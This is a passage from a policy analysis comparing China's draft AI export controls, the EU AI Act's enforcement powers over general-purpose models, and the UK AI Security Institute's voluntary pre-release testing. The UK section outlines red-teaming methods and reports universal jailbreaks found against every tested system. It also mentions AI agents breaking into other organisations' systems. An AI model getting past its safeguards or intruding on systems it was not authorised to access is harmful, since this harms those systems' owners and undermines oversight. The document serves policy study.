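ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with an interim registration, and thinks the ministry is collecting data before it decides what to license. Companies must report the recipient, destination, use and expected price. The form also covers exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk suggests may refer to publishing code or sharing it within a corporate group. The announcement requires companies to report but does not make them wait for permission. Each company also decides for itself whether its technology is on the list, so those that read the entries most narrowly will report least.

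### Three tests for an advanced model

The draft would require a licence to export the core technology of a leading model, which includes its weights, source code, architecture and training methods. A model counts as leading if it was trained with at least 10^26 operations, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten. The number of parameters, or weights, is a rough measure of a model's size. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) combines the size threshold with training on important data, but the law firms treat the two as separate grounds.

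No Chinese model meets the compute test yet. Its threshold is the same as California's, and ChinaTalk, using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, puts the largest Chinese training runs at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of that threshold. Four models already meet the size test: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8.

A model can pass one test and fail the other because of a design called mixture of experts. Such a model has many parameters but uses only a small part of them for each token, the word or word fragment that it processes. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token. One of the Qwen models has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which, going by its name, 95 billion are active at a time. If Alibaba trained it on 30 trillion tokens, a figure chosen here for illustration, the run would take

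6 × (95 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 operations.

A model that used all 2.4 trillion parameters for every token would need about 4.3 × 10^26 operations to train on the same text, more than four times the compute threshold. Companies that are short of chips have good reason to use only some of the parameters for each token, and a parameter threshold covers their models when a compute threshold does not. However, a parameter threshold is easier to avoid, since a developer can stop just under 2 trillion. It may also soon cover many models. Alibaba announced plans in September for models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, and ChinaTalk expects the next releases from DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Z.ai to exceed 2 trillion.

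The ranking test gives officials the most discretion. They would look at public evaluations of overall performance, special skills, worldwide usage, safety, training efficiency or other qualities, but the draft does not name a ranking body, and leaderboards often disagree. Read literally, the test could require an export licence for a modest model because it was one of the ten safest in the world. Because the test uses a model's rank at the time of export, a competitor's release of a better model could also change whether it needs a licence.

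### What counts as an export, and who decides

A model is a file, and a foreigner can use it without ever receiving it. The ministry's answer, which 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, reported for the Xinhua news agency, is that a model counts as exported if restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) works through what this means for a company with a restricted model. If the ministries adopt the draft as proposed, the outcomes would be these:

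| What the company does with a restricted model | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Foreign users reach it through an app, a website or a programming interface | not an export of the model |
| It puts a light version on phones or computers | not an export of the model |
| It runs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | export, but an automatic licence may be available |
| It hands the weights to a foreign customer | export, needs a licence even if the company keeps the intellectual property |
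| It publishes the weights for anyone to download | export, but an automatic licence may be available |
| Others pass on weights that are already public | outside the controls |

An automatic licence means that the export can go ahead almost as soon as the company reports it. For open-weight releases, the draft would therefore do little more than notify officials of each one. On foreign access, it is milder than the ideas officials had discussed with companies in July. A company that serves a powerful model only to foreigners, from servers in China, would need neither a filing number nor an export licence. A foreign hacker could still use such a service, so the rules would protect the technology better than they would protect people who might be attacked with it.

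MOFCOM and the science ministry decide what goes into the catalogue. Under China's regulations on technology trade, the commerce and science authorities also decide on licences, and they have 30 working days for a first review. The exporter may negotiate in substance with a foreign buyer only after that review. Once the exporter has signed a contract, the authorities have another 15 working days to make a final decision. Provincial offices handle applications. ByteDance, for example, applied to Beijing's commerce bureau in September 2020, weeks after the ministries had added recommendation algorithms to the catalogue and so gained a say over any sale of TikTok. Together, the two reviews would take nine working weeks, which is long for a product that its maker replaces every few months, so the automatic licence is valuable.

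The ministries had not adopted the revised catalogue by early December 2026. The comment period ended on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), published on 3 December, still describes it as a proposal. The previous revision, which suggests the likely pace, took 194 days. MOFCOM opened that consultation on 2 January 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*, and the changes took effect on 15 July under MOFCOM's *关于调整发布《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》的公告* (2025). At the same pace, the AI entries would take effect in late April 2027.

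### What companies did before the rules were final

Some developers changed their products within weeks of the draft. Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg on 17 November 2026 that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot were less able to attack computer systems and better at defending them. Tencent had removed cyber functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it that month, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. The report includes no independent measurement of how much the models' ability to attack fell.

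The cyber changes fit the draft well. A model that cannot write advanced malicious code would not fall under the ban, so a company that removes the skill need not argue with officials about thresholds. But the companies had other reasons too. Researchers at the security firm CrowdStrike had said in October that hackers were using DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries, a finding that could harm a developer's reputation. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, told an audience in Hong Kong that models' cyber ability would reach a point "where it's actually possible to do harm". In the United States, Anthropic had restricted access to its Mythos Preview model, though no Chinese export rule applied to the company.

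State pressure is a weaker explanation for Alibaba's decision to withhold the weights. Under the draft, publishing them would have qualified for an automatic licence, and weights already public would have stayed outside the controls. ChinaTalk pointed out that this gives companies an incentive to release large open models before the rule becomes final. Alibaba's main reason for withholding the weights was probably commercial, since a developer that keeps its weights can charge everyone who uses the model. Alibaba had also withheld the weights of Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max in 2025, long before the draft. Still, it had attended the July talks about foreign access, and a company that expects tighter rules later might prefer a form of sale that the ministry has said it will not restrict.

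The dates don't show whether companies acted on their own or in response to the state, because the companies knew of the plans early. IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reprints a ministry statement that officials had heard the views of the main companies before publishing the draft export controls. Z.ai reviewed the security of its GLM-5.3 model and warned organisations of weaknesses in their systems before it released the weights in August, two months before the draft. Z.ai appears to have acted ahead of the state, but it had also attended the July talks.

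### How tight the direction is

Chinese developers started publishing their weights for commercial reasons. ChinaTalk describes it as a way for companies behind the frontier to win trust and users abroad while giving up revenue. Xi endorsed openness at a Shanghai conference in July 2026, a year and a half after DeepSeek's open model had surprised the world. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) points out that the next heading in Xi's speech was security and control, and argues that the leadership wants these as well as openness and has not decided how to balance them. A company looking to the speech for orders could have found support for either releasing or withholding its weights. In The Straits Times, the columnist Catherine Thorbecke's *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) reads the October draft as a demonstration that Beijing could stop the outflow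 of open models if it chose to.

The known cases fit that reading better than they fit daily supervision. Officials closed an app, reversed a sale and kept founders in the country, each time in response to something a company had already done. No public case shows them telling a laboratory what to train or which dangerous skills to test for, although such an instruction could easily stay secret.

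Different parts of the state have different interests. Local governments compete for AI companies, and in March 2025 state-backed investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu all put money into Zhipu. An official whose city owns part of a developer has a reason to help it grow, which may conflict with a ministry's wish to slow it down. Similarly, a local office that receives export applications may answer to a government that wants the exporter to do well. In July 2025 Xi complained that provinces were all crowding into AI, computing power and electric vehicles, and asked whether every one of them needed to. His complaint was about investment, not safety, and there is no public record of a province defying a ministry over a dangerous model.

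## The EU AI Act's powers over general-purpose models

A developer does not need official permission to release an AI model in the European Union. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, gives developers duties and lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, check compliance. The Commission can demand documents, test a model, require its withdrawal and impose fines. Most of this control comes after release, whereas a Chinese filing office can keep a chatbot off the market until the developer meets its requirements. The EU's duties also apply to the model itself, while the Chinese review covers only services for the public.

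### Who supervises models and who supervises uses

The Act distinguishes general-purpose AI models, such as those OpenAI trains, from AI systems, which are products that run on a model, such as chatbots or tools for ranking job applicants. The Commission alone enforces the rules for models, wherever the developer has its headquarters, and does so through the AI Office, one of its departments. Under Article 3, every reference in the Act to the AI Office counts as a reference to the Commission.

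The AI Office is not an independent agency and answers to the same commissioners who negotiate trade with the United States. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign its code of practice for AI models. The commissioners therefore have reasons unrelated to safety to treat a developer leniently or harshly.

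Two other bodies advise the AI Office but cannot give orders to developers. The AI Board has one representative from each member state, and the AI Office must consult it before evaluating a model. The Scientific Panel has 60 independent experts, who can send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model and can ask the Commission to request information from its developer. The panel had only recently met for the first time when the Commission announced the start of enforcement in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

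National authorities supervise most uses of AI. If a recruitment firm in Lyon uses one of OpenAI's models to build a tool that ranks job applicants, a French authority supervises the tool and the AI Office supervises the model. The AI Office supervises both ChatGPT and its underlying model, because OpenAI makes both. It also supervises AI systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. A national authority that suspects a breach in one of these systems can ask the AI Office to act, which has up to four months to say whether it will.

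### Duties by article

Article 53 applies to every general-purpose model on the EU market. The developer must keep technical documentation that the AI Office can request, give usable information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers who publish a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a systemic risk.

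Under Article 51, a model poses a systemic risk if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10^25 operations. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching this threshold, or of learning that it will. The notice can therefore arrive during training, when the Chinese filing system has no information about a model. The developer may argue that its model is less capable than the compute suggests, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

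The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold, using criteria such as test results, the number of users and the tools a model can use. It can change the threshold too, unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects. These powers can correct some of the errors of a fixed compute threshold, but someone must first notice a dangerous model below it, because the developer has no duty to report the model.

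Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The developer must:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess systemic risks at EU level and reduce them;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible remedies;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

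According to the European Commission, the risks include loss of control over AI, offensive hacking, harmful manipulation, threats to fundamental rights, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents. The list covers the dangers for which China's 2025 standard has no test questions. But the Act sets no pass mark for any of them, such as a limit on how much a model may help with a nerve agent or how often it may evade its operators in a test.

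### The Code of Practice

These articles are short, so the AI Office invited independent experts to write a code of practice that explains how developers can comply. They published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency and copyright for all general-purpose models, and a chapter on safety and security for models with systemic risk.

A company that follows the safety chapter first writes a framework describing how it will identify and measure risks and how much of each it will accept. It then tests the model, normally with the help of independent outside evaluators. It may skip outside evaluators if the model closely resembles an earlier one that proved safe, or if it has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. If the company finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it must not release the model until it has reduced the risk. If it goes ahead, it sends the AI Office a model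 report with its reasoning.

The chapter also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, which Article 55 does not. An initial report is due within two days of the developer learning that a model may have caused serious disruption to critical infrastructure. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (including the theft of a model's weights), ten days for a death and fifteen days for serious harm to health. These periods start when the developer learns of the incident, so there is no deadline for an incident it never notices.

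The developer thus chooses the limit it will be held to, which is the main weakness of the safety chapter as a means of control. The AI Office can object to a lax limit but has no official figure to compare it with, whereas a Chinese official can check an answer rate against the 90 percent mark. A fixed limit would be easier to enforce but hard to set sensibly, because there is no agreed measure of how close a model is to giving useful help with a biological weapon.

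The European Commission's list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but none of the large Chinese developers. Meta declined to sign. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

Meta has the same legal duties as the signatories, but the AI Office checks its compliance differently. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission promises signatories more trust. Under the Commission's guidelines, other developers can expect more requests for information and have to answer in more detail (Christoph 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The Commission must also take a developer's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. Most observers expect this to mean smaller fines for signatories, although the wording would also allow a larger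 fine for a company that signed the Code and then broke its commitments.

Signing the Code of Practice does not prove compliance, and the AI Office can still find that a signatory has broken the law. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains that the Commission and the AI Board have judged the Code adequate, so a developer may rely on it to show that it meets Articles 53 and 55. But when the EU amended the Act in July 2026, the legislators noted that such codes have limited legal effect and do not create a presumption of conformity.

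### From a request for documents to a withdrawal

The Act arranges the Commission's powers over models roughly from mild to severe. At each stage, the AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer.

Under *Article 91*, the European Commission can request the documentation that a developer has to keep and any further information the Commission needs to judge compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The developer remains responsible for any answers its lawyers give.

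*Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, either because the documents are not enough or to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The Office may appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a set of procedural rules from July 2026, defines what access means. The Commission can ask for the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that the developer gives its own staff. It can set a minimum speed so that a slow connection does not spoil the tests. It can also require the developer to switch off logging of the testers' activity, because the developer could otherwise read their prompts and block only those.

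The Commission can also require changes under *Article 93*, which lists three kinds of measure: steps to comply with the developer's legal duties, steps to reduce a risk, and restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model. The Commission can demand that a developer reduce a risk only if an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The article's only test for a withdrawal is that it must be necessary and appropriate, which leaves the Commission wide discretion and gives a developer ample room to challenge the decision in court.

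During the dialogue, a developer can instead offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make these binding by decision and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often promise to change their conduct and so avoid a finding that they broke the rules. The procedure is faster than a contested case, but it works only as well as the commitments, which the company drafts. The Commission can reopen the matter if the company breaks its promise.

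Under Article 93, the Commission can only "request" these measures, and it cannot carry any of them out itself. Developers can be fined for ignoring a request, which makes it hard to refuse. The Act's articles on models apply only to the developer, so the Commission could not use them to order a cloud company to stop selling access.

### How large a fine, and how fast

According to the European Commission's text of *Article 101*, a fine may not exceed 3 percent of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit therefore applies to developers with a turnover below €500 million. A hypothetical developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, while one with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 15 percent of its turnover.

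The same ceilings apply whether the developer broke a duty, withheld information, refused access or ignored a demand to withdraw its model. Article 101 sets no lower ceiling for withholding information or access, although Christoph gives one of 1 percent or €7.5 million. Those figures match the Act's separate penalty for giving false information about AI systems.

The maximum fine for refusing to withdraw a dangerous model is no higher than the maximum for poor paperwork. For the invented company, €600 million is about eleven days of sales. A company that expected a withdrawal to cost much more than that might prefer to risk the fine. But it couldn't be sure how the Commission and the public would react to open defiance, and the Commission could start new proceedings if the breach continued.

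Fining a developer also takes time, because the Commission must first send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The developer may see the evidence in the Commission's file. The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Each new step in its investigation restarts the five-year period, up to a total of ten years. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

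In urgent cases, the procedural rules let the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. If a new model gave anyone working instructions for making a nerve agent, this would be the quickest route, because the Commission would not need to finish an evaluation first. This power is also the closest EU equivalent to China's power to refuse a filing number.

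The interim power has two weaknesses. The Commission can use it only when a developer appears to have breached the Act, so it could not act against a developer that met all its duties but still released a dangerous model. The power's legal basis is also uncertain. The EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, contains a power to order interim measures, but the AI Act has no such clause for models. The Commission instead put the interim power in the detailed arrangements and safeguards for fining procedures that the AI Act requires it to write. A developer that received an urgent ban would probably argue that only Parliament and the Council could have created the power.

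### What changed in the summer of 2026

The duties for new models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until its powers under Articles 91 to 93 and 101 began on 2 August 2026. The procedural rules, including the power to order interim measures, followed on 10 August 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini noted that models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so a developer may have to comply for its newest model but not yet for an older one that it still sells.

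The Commission also opened new channels that give the AI Office some evidence from outside developers' own documents. Employees and others who work with a developer can report breaches through a secure whistleblower tool, and companies that build on a model can complain about its developer.

The Commission played down the change in a question-and-answer page, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Since 2025 the AI Office has held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with developers, which it described as its "first tool of choice". It said that the dialogues would continue and perhaps intensify, and that it might use its formal powers where they fell short. The approach makes sense for a regulator that is still learning how these models work. But the dialogues leave little public record, so outsiders can't tell whether the developers that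 took part changed their practices.

The other change came from the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026. Most coverage described it as a delay because it postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not amend developers' duties under Articles 53 and 55 or the Commission's powers under Articles 91 to 93 and 101, although it removed the option of approving a code of practice by a formal legal act. It also gave the AI Office stronger powers over AI systems, so the Office can now do more about a developer's chatbot than about the model inside it.

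| Power of the AI Office | Over a model | Over a chatbot from the same developer |
|---|---|---|
| Demand information | yes | yes |
| Demand access for testing | yes | yes |
| Require withdrawal | yes | yes |
| Enter offices in the EU, copy records and question staff | no | yes |
| Impose a daily penalty until the company complies | no | yes, up to 5% of average daily turnover |
| Highest fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 3% or €15 million for most breaches, 7% or €35 million for banned practices |

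For the invented company, the daily penalty could reach about €2.7 million. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments for model developers only in a sentence about how to calculate them, and no clause gives the Commission the power to impose them. This looks like a drafting error in the original Act that the Omnibus did not fix.

The stronger powers might still help the AI Office regulate models. The Omnibus allows it to use inspection findings for the purposes of the AI Act, including the rules on models. If officials inspected a company over its chatbot and found evidence that it had hidden a safety test of the underlying model, they could probably use that evidence. But they could not invent a suspicion about the chatbot to justify an inspection, and they could inspect only premises in the EU, where most frontier developers do little of their training.

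### Testing and internal use

Article 2 of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. As in China, the exemption is meant to leave laboratories free to experiment. It does not cover tests of AI in real-world conditions, but the Act's explanation of that phrase mainly concerns ordinary product trials.

The EU treats internal use more strictly than China does. The European Commission's *General AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) reads the Act's preamble to mean that a model counts as on the market once its developer puts it into service in its own system. The exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk. On this reading, a developer whose engineers in Paris used its most capable model as a coding agent would have to meet the duties of Articles 53 and 55, even if it never sold the model.

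It is hard to say when testing ends and internal use begins. An engineer who asks an unreleased agent to repair the company's software both gets the repair and learns how well the agent works. The developer can call this a test and the AI Office can call it internal use, and the duty to report a serious incident may depend on who is right. A court could also reject the Commission's reading, because the preamble helps to interpret the Act but does not create duties by itself.

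The AI Office knows that such a model exists, because the duty to notify applies once training passes the threshold. At that stage, however, its means of acting are weak or open to dispute.

### Staff and evaluators

Using these powers requires people who can read a developer's test results and find what is missing. In May 2026, Christoph called the unit that oversees models with systemic risk small, and the supply of independent evaluators even smaller. He cited a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise models by 2030. He added that the Commission team enforcing the Digital Services Act, which opened its first proceedings within months, was larger and could draw on years of competition cases.

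The Commission has answered only in part. It said on its question-and-answer page that the AI Office had set up the structures and competencies needed to use its powers, but did not give a number of staff. It has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on the verification of AI systems, as the AI Office's lead scientific adviser. Parliament and the Council wrote into the Omnibus that the AI Office must have adequate resources, but the clause is subject to the normal budget procedure, so it guarantees no particular sum. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office more AI systems to supervise.

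More money would not quickly solve the shortage of evaluators. Few people outside the developers have tested frontier models in depth, and many of those who have did so under contract to a developer. When the Commission appoints an outside expert, its procedural rules require it to consider any contract the expert has had with any developer in at least the previous 12 months, and any earlier evaluations the expert has done for the Commission. Neither automatically disqualifies a candidate, but each counts as a possible threat to independence, and the most experienced candidates are the most likely to have both.

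## The United Kingdom's voluntary testing without a frontier AI law

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) employs specialists who examine frontier models before release at the developers' invitation, but no British official can require a developer to give them access. The European Commission, by contrast, can demand a model's weights but is short of people who know how to test them. Parliament had passed no law on frontier models by early December 2026. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November, concludes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a new model, that a developer will disclose an incident, or that anyone will act when the state and the developer disagree about a model's safety.

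### AISI and the departments around it

The government founded AISI in November 2023, at the time of an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when ministers renamed it and narrowed its work to risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime. They said it would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. Its list of hazards is therefore close to the European Commission's list of systemic risks, except that it omits fundamental rights, and has almost nothing in common with the first pages of a Chinese filing assessment.

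AISI is part of the civil service and has no power to license, fine or prohibit anything. It can test models and report the results, but any action on them has to come from elsewhere. Being inside government does give it ready access to the prime minister. In a letter in November 2026, it briefed the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on the growing risks of AI, and he asked it to publish the letter.

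The former Department for Science, Innovation and Technology was responsible for AI until Burnham took office in July 2026 and reorganised the ministries. According to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), its former AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, now holds the post jointly in the Cabinet Office and the business department, and attends Cabinet. The culture department has taken over the cyber security bill that the science department drafted, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. The subject is now spread over three departments, which may be why Burnham has announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he will chair.

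Existing regulators hold most of the legal powers. When asked whether AISI would get statutory powers, a minister replied that "most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use" (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* counts at least 13 British regulators with some responsibility for AI, and none of them deals with AI alone.

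### How AISI gets to see a model

At Bletchley, developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta backed a plan for governments to test new models before and after release. The British government later signed separate memorandums of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These describe areas of cooperation and are not legally binding. Most of the practical terms, such as how many days testers get and which version of the model they test, are confidential.

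Testing before release usually has two parts. The testers first check what the model can do, such as whether it can navigate a computer network or help a novice with laboratory work. For this they need a version that the developer has not trained to refuse such requests, because a model that refuses may still have the skill. They then attack the version that the public will get, to see how much work it takes to get past its protections. AISI reports the weaknesses to the developer privately, since publishing them early would help attackers.

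The public later gets a summary of the test results. In December 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* announced AISI's first Frontier AI Trends Report, which drew on two years of tests in cyber security, chemistry, biology and other fields. The testers had found a way around the protections of every system they tried. But the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general method that defeats a model's safety rules, had risen about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. Such figures help ministers see where the technology is heading but are less useful for deciding whether a particular model should go on sale, though AISI has since published results on named models.

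In September 2025, OpenAI described in unusual detail how this work changes a product. AISI's testers had spent months attacking the protections against biological misuse in GPT-5 and in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a web browser for its user. OpenAI gave them prototypes of its safeguards, a model it had not trained to refuse, and settings with some protections switched off, so they could attack each protection separately. The testers sent more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI addressed some with engineering fixes, some by enforcing its usage policies, and some by retraining its classifiers, the smaller models that screen conversations for dangerous content.

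This feedback loop worked without any legal threat. However, the account comes from OpenAI itself, and the repairs took engineers' time but did not prevent the launch. It is therefore weak evidence of what a developer would do if AISI's findings called for a six-month delay.

### When a developer says no

A developer that withholds its model from AISI breaks no law, and some reportedly did so early on. Computer Weekly described MPs' concern in 2024 over Politico reports that AISI could not get some models before release, despite the undertaking at Bletchley. The MPs asked the next government to name any developer that did not submit its models. Naming developers requires no legislation and might influence a company that sells to banks and hospitals. It would have less effect on developers that have never promised anything, such as most Chinese ones.

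A developer can also accept the test, read the findings and release the model unchanged. AISI could publish its results in protest, but a company that expects this may not share its next model. The remaining option is to pass the matter to ministers, who can only make requests of the company. Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November 2026 and, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, pressed them on what they were seeing in their own research. Narayan said in an October speech that developers should not release a system whose risks they could not control.

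The companies say they would comply with that request anyway. According to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, developers told the business committee that they would not release unsafe models, but they apply different safety thresholds and each judges for itself whether its model meets them. The European Code of Practice has the same weakness, but the Commission can at least impose fines.

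### Laws that touch frontier models indirectly

Several British authorities have strong powers they could use against an AI developer if the facts fit a law written for another purpose.

| Law | Who uses it | What they can order | What has to be at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR and Data Protection Act 2018 | Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) | hand over information, submit to an inspection, stop using personal data; fines up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | misuse of personal data, in training or in a chatbot |
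| Online Safety Act 2023 | Ofcom, the communications regulator | better protection of users; fines up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue; with a court's approval, blocking in the UK | illegal content, or content harmful to children, on a service the Act covers |
| Enterprise Act 2002; Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 | Competition and Markets Authority | block or undo a merger, set rules of conduct for dominant digital companies; fines up to 10% of worldwide turnover | harm to competition or consumers |
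| National Security and Investment Act 2021 | ministers | block or undo a deal, or attach conditions to it | a change of control over a company or asset that threatens national security |

The maximum fines under the first three laws are higher than the EU's for model developers. The ICO's power to stop the use of personal data may be the most drastic of these penalties, because a chatbot can hardly run without processing what its users type. The ICO also has regular contact with developers. After AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, it told Reuters that it was monitoring developments, according to ITPro's *Reports*.

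These powers are a poor fit for the earlier example of a dangerous chatbot. A recipe for a nerve agent contains no personal data and does not harm competition, and the investment law does not help because nobody is buying the company. Ofcom might treat the recipe as terrorist content, but the Online Safety Act as passed in 2023 covered a chatbot mainly where it searched the web or let users share material with one another. Ministers could make emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 if they could show that existing law was not enough, but these lapse after 30 days. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that ministers have also rejected a standing "kill switch", a power to have a model turned off in an emergency, and argues that such a switch could work only by international agreement.

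The British state could probably stop the chatbot eventually if it found a suitable law and the company did not resist, but it would spend the first weeks working out which official had the authority to act.

### Does asking work better than compelling?

Ministers have defended the voluntary arrangement by pointing to its results. Narayan said in August 2026 that Britain's access to models before release was "really, really unique" and that only the United States had the same. A reasonable explanation is that developers can show AISI unfinished models and their weak points without giving evidence to an office that can fine them, so their engineers can speak freely without lawyers present. Cooperation can also start whenever both sides like, whereas a legal duty needs a trigger, such as a compute threshold or a sale, and companies might do no more than the law requires. OpenAI gave testers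 much more access to its safeguards than most statutes would have required.

Britain's bargaining power is also limited, because a foreign company that disliked a British testing law could launch its model late in Britain or not at all.

The weakness of voluntary testing is that access can be withdrawn. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release, but regards its reliance on developers' goodwill as under threat. Access did stop for a time in 2026, when the Trump administration, rather than the developers, blocked testing bodies outside the United States from seeing frontier models (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). AISI had resumed testing by 12 October, when Narayan announced that its tests included Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

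This does not prove that Britain needs a legal power of access, because an American company ordered by Washington not to share a model and by London to share it would almost certainly obey Washington. A British statute could, however, have barred the sale in Britain of any model AISI had not seen. That would have put pressure on Washington as well as on the company, but British users would have gone without the model if nobody gave way. Whether such a ban is worthwhile depends mostly on how much foreign developers want British customers, and neither side of the debate has much evidence on that.

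The business committee wants to keep developers' goodwill while adding legal powers. Its report proposes a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could require independent checks of safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or forbid a release, and suspend a service. Neither the EU's AI Act nor China's filing rules give officials an express power to pause training. AISI would continue to supply technical evidence. If its findings can reach the regulator, developers have reason to treat AISI as the regulator. Otherwise, the regulator has to build a second team of testers from the same small pool of experts.

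### Calls for an AI bill, and the government's answer

In January 2025 the UK government accepted that AI-specific legislation was necessary and promised to consult shortly on binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, as the Society for Computers and Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025) reported. Neither Keir Starmer's government nor Burnham's has introduced a bill.

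Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, called for one on 14 September 2026. Its complaint is that British law applies to AI mainly when somebody puts it to use, and so leaves responsibility with the user and not the designer. In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), it points out that regulators can neither test a system before release nor prevent the release. It recommends:

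- a single independent AI regulator, set up by statute, that writes codes of practice, demands transparency and punishes breaches;
- duties for everyone in the supply chain, graded by risk and by the role each company plays;
- prior approval for systems with a high risk of harming human rights;
- outright bans on some uses, after a public consultation.

Prior approval would give Britain the kind of control over release that the Chinese filing office has, though to enforce different constraints. The committee worries chiefly about discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge automated decisions about them, subjects largely outside AISI's work. It also listed the development of very powerful systems, such as artificial superintelligence, as a candidate for prohibition, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. The ICO was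 less alarmed, telling the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation".

The government had two months to respond and does not appear to have published a formal reply by early December. Narayan had told Reuters in August that he would look at compulsory testing before release if regulation seemed the best way to protect the public. On 12 October he promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and proposed changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, so that organisations would identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. Ministers have resisted a single regulator for cyber security, which some peers want to write into the same bill. In these statements, ministers have neither accepted nor rejected the committee's AI bill.

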